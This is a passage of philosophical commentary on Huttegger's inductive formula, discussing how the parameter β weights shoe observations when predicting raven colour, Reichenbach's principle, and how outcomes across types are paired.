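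The drawback of a positive β is that the influence of shoes on predictions about ravens never disappears. If a million observed ravens are all black, one in ten of a million observed shoes is black, and β is 0.5, the predicted chance that the next raven is black is still only 70 per cent. This violates a principle named after the philosopher Hans Reichenbach, that predictions should approach the observed frequency if that frequency has a limit.

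Huttegger thinks the principle should not apply when two types depend on one another throughout, and suggests that metals might be such a case. Osmium, platinum and rhodium share important chemical properties, so they may conduct electricity for a common reason. That may be right for metals, but a million black ravens should outweigh any number of shoes, so β ought to be 0 for ravens and shoes.

β can also measure how much someone trusts a source of information instead of how similar two types are. It may then exceed 1, if observations of the second type are more reliable than observations of the first. If β stands for similarity, Huttegger finds it reasonable to keep it at 1 or below, since nothing is more similar to a type than the type itself.

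To use the formula, people must also have already decided which outcome in one type corresponds to which outcome in the other. The formula adds black shoes to black ravens because both have the label "black". Someone could instead pair white shoes with black ravens, and black shoes with white ravens, and still satisfy all of Huttegger's assumptions. For that person, every white shoe would make the next raven more likely to be black.
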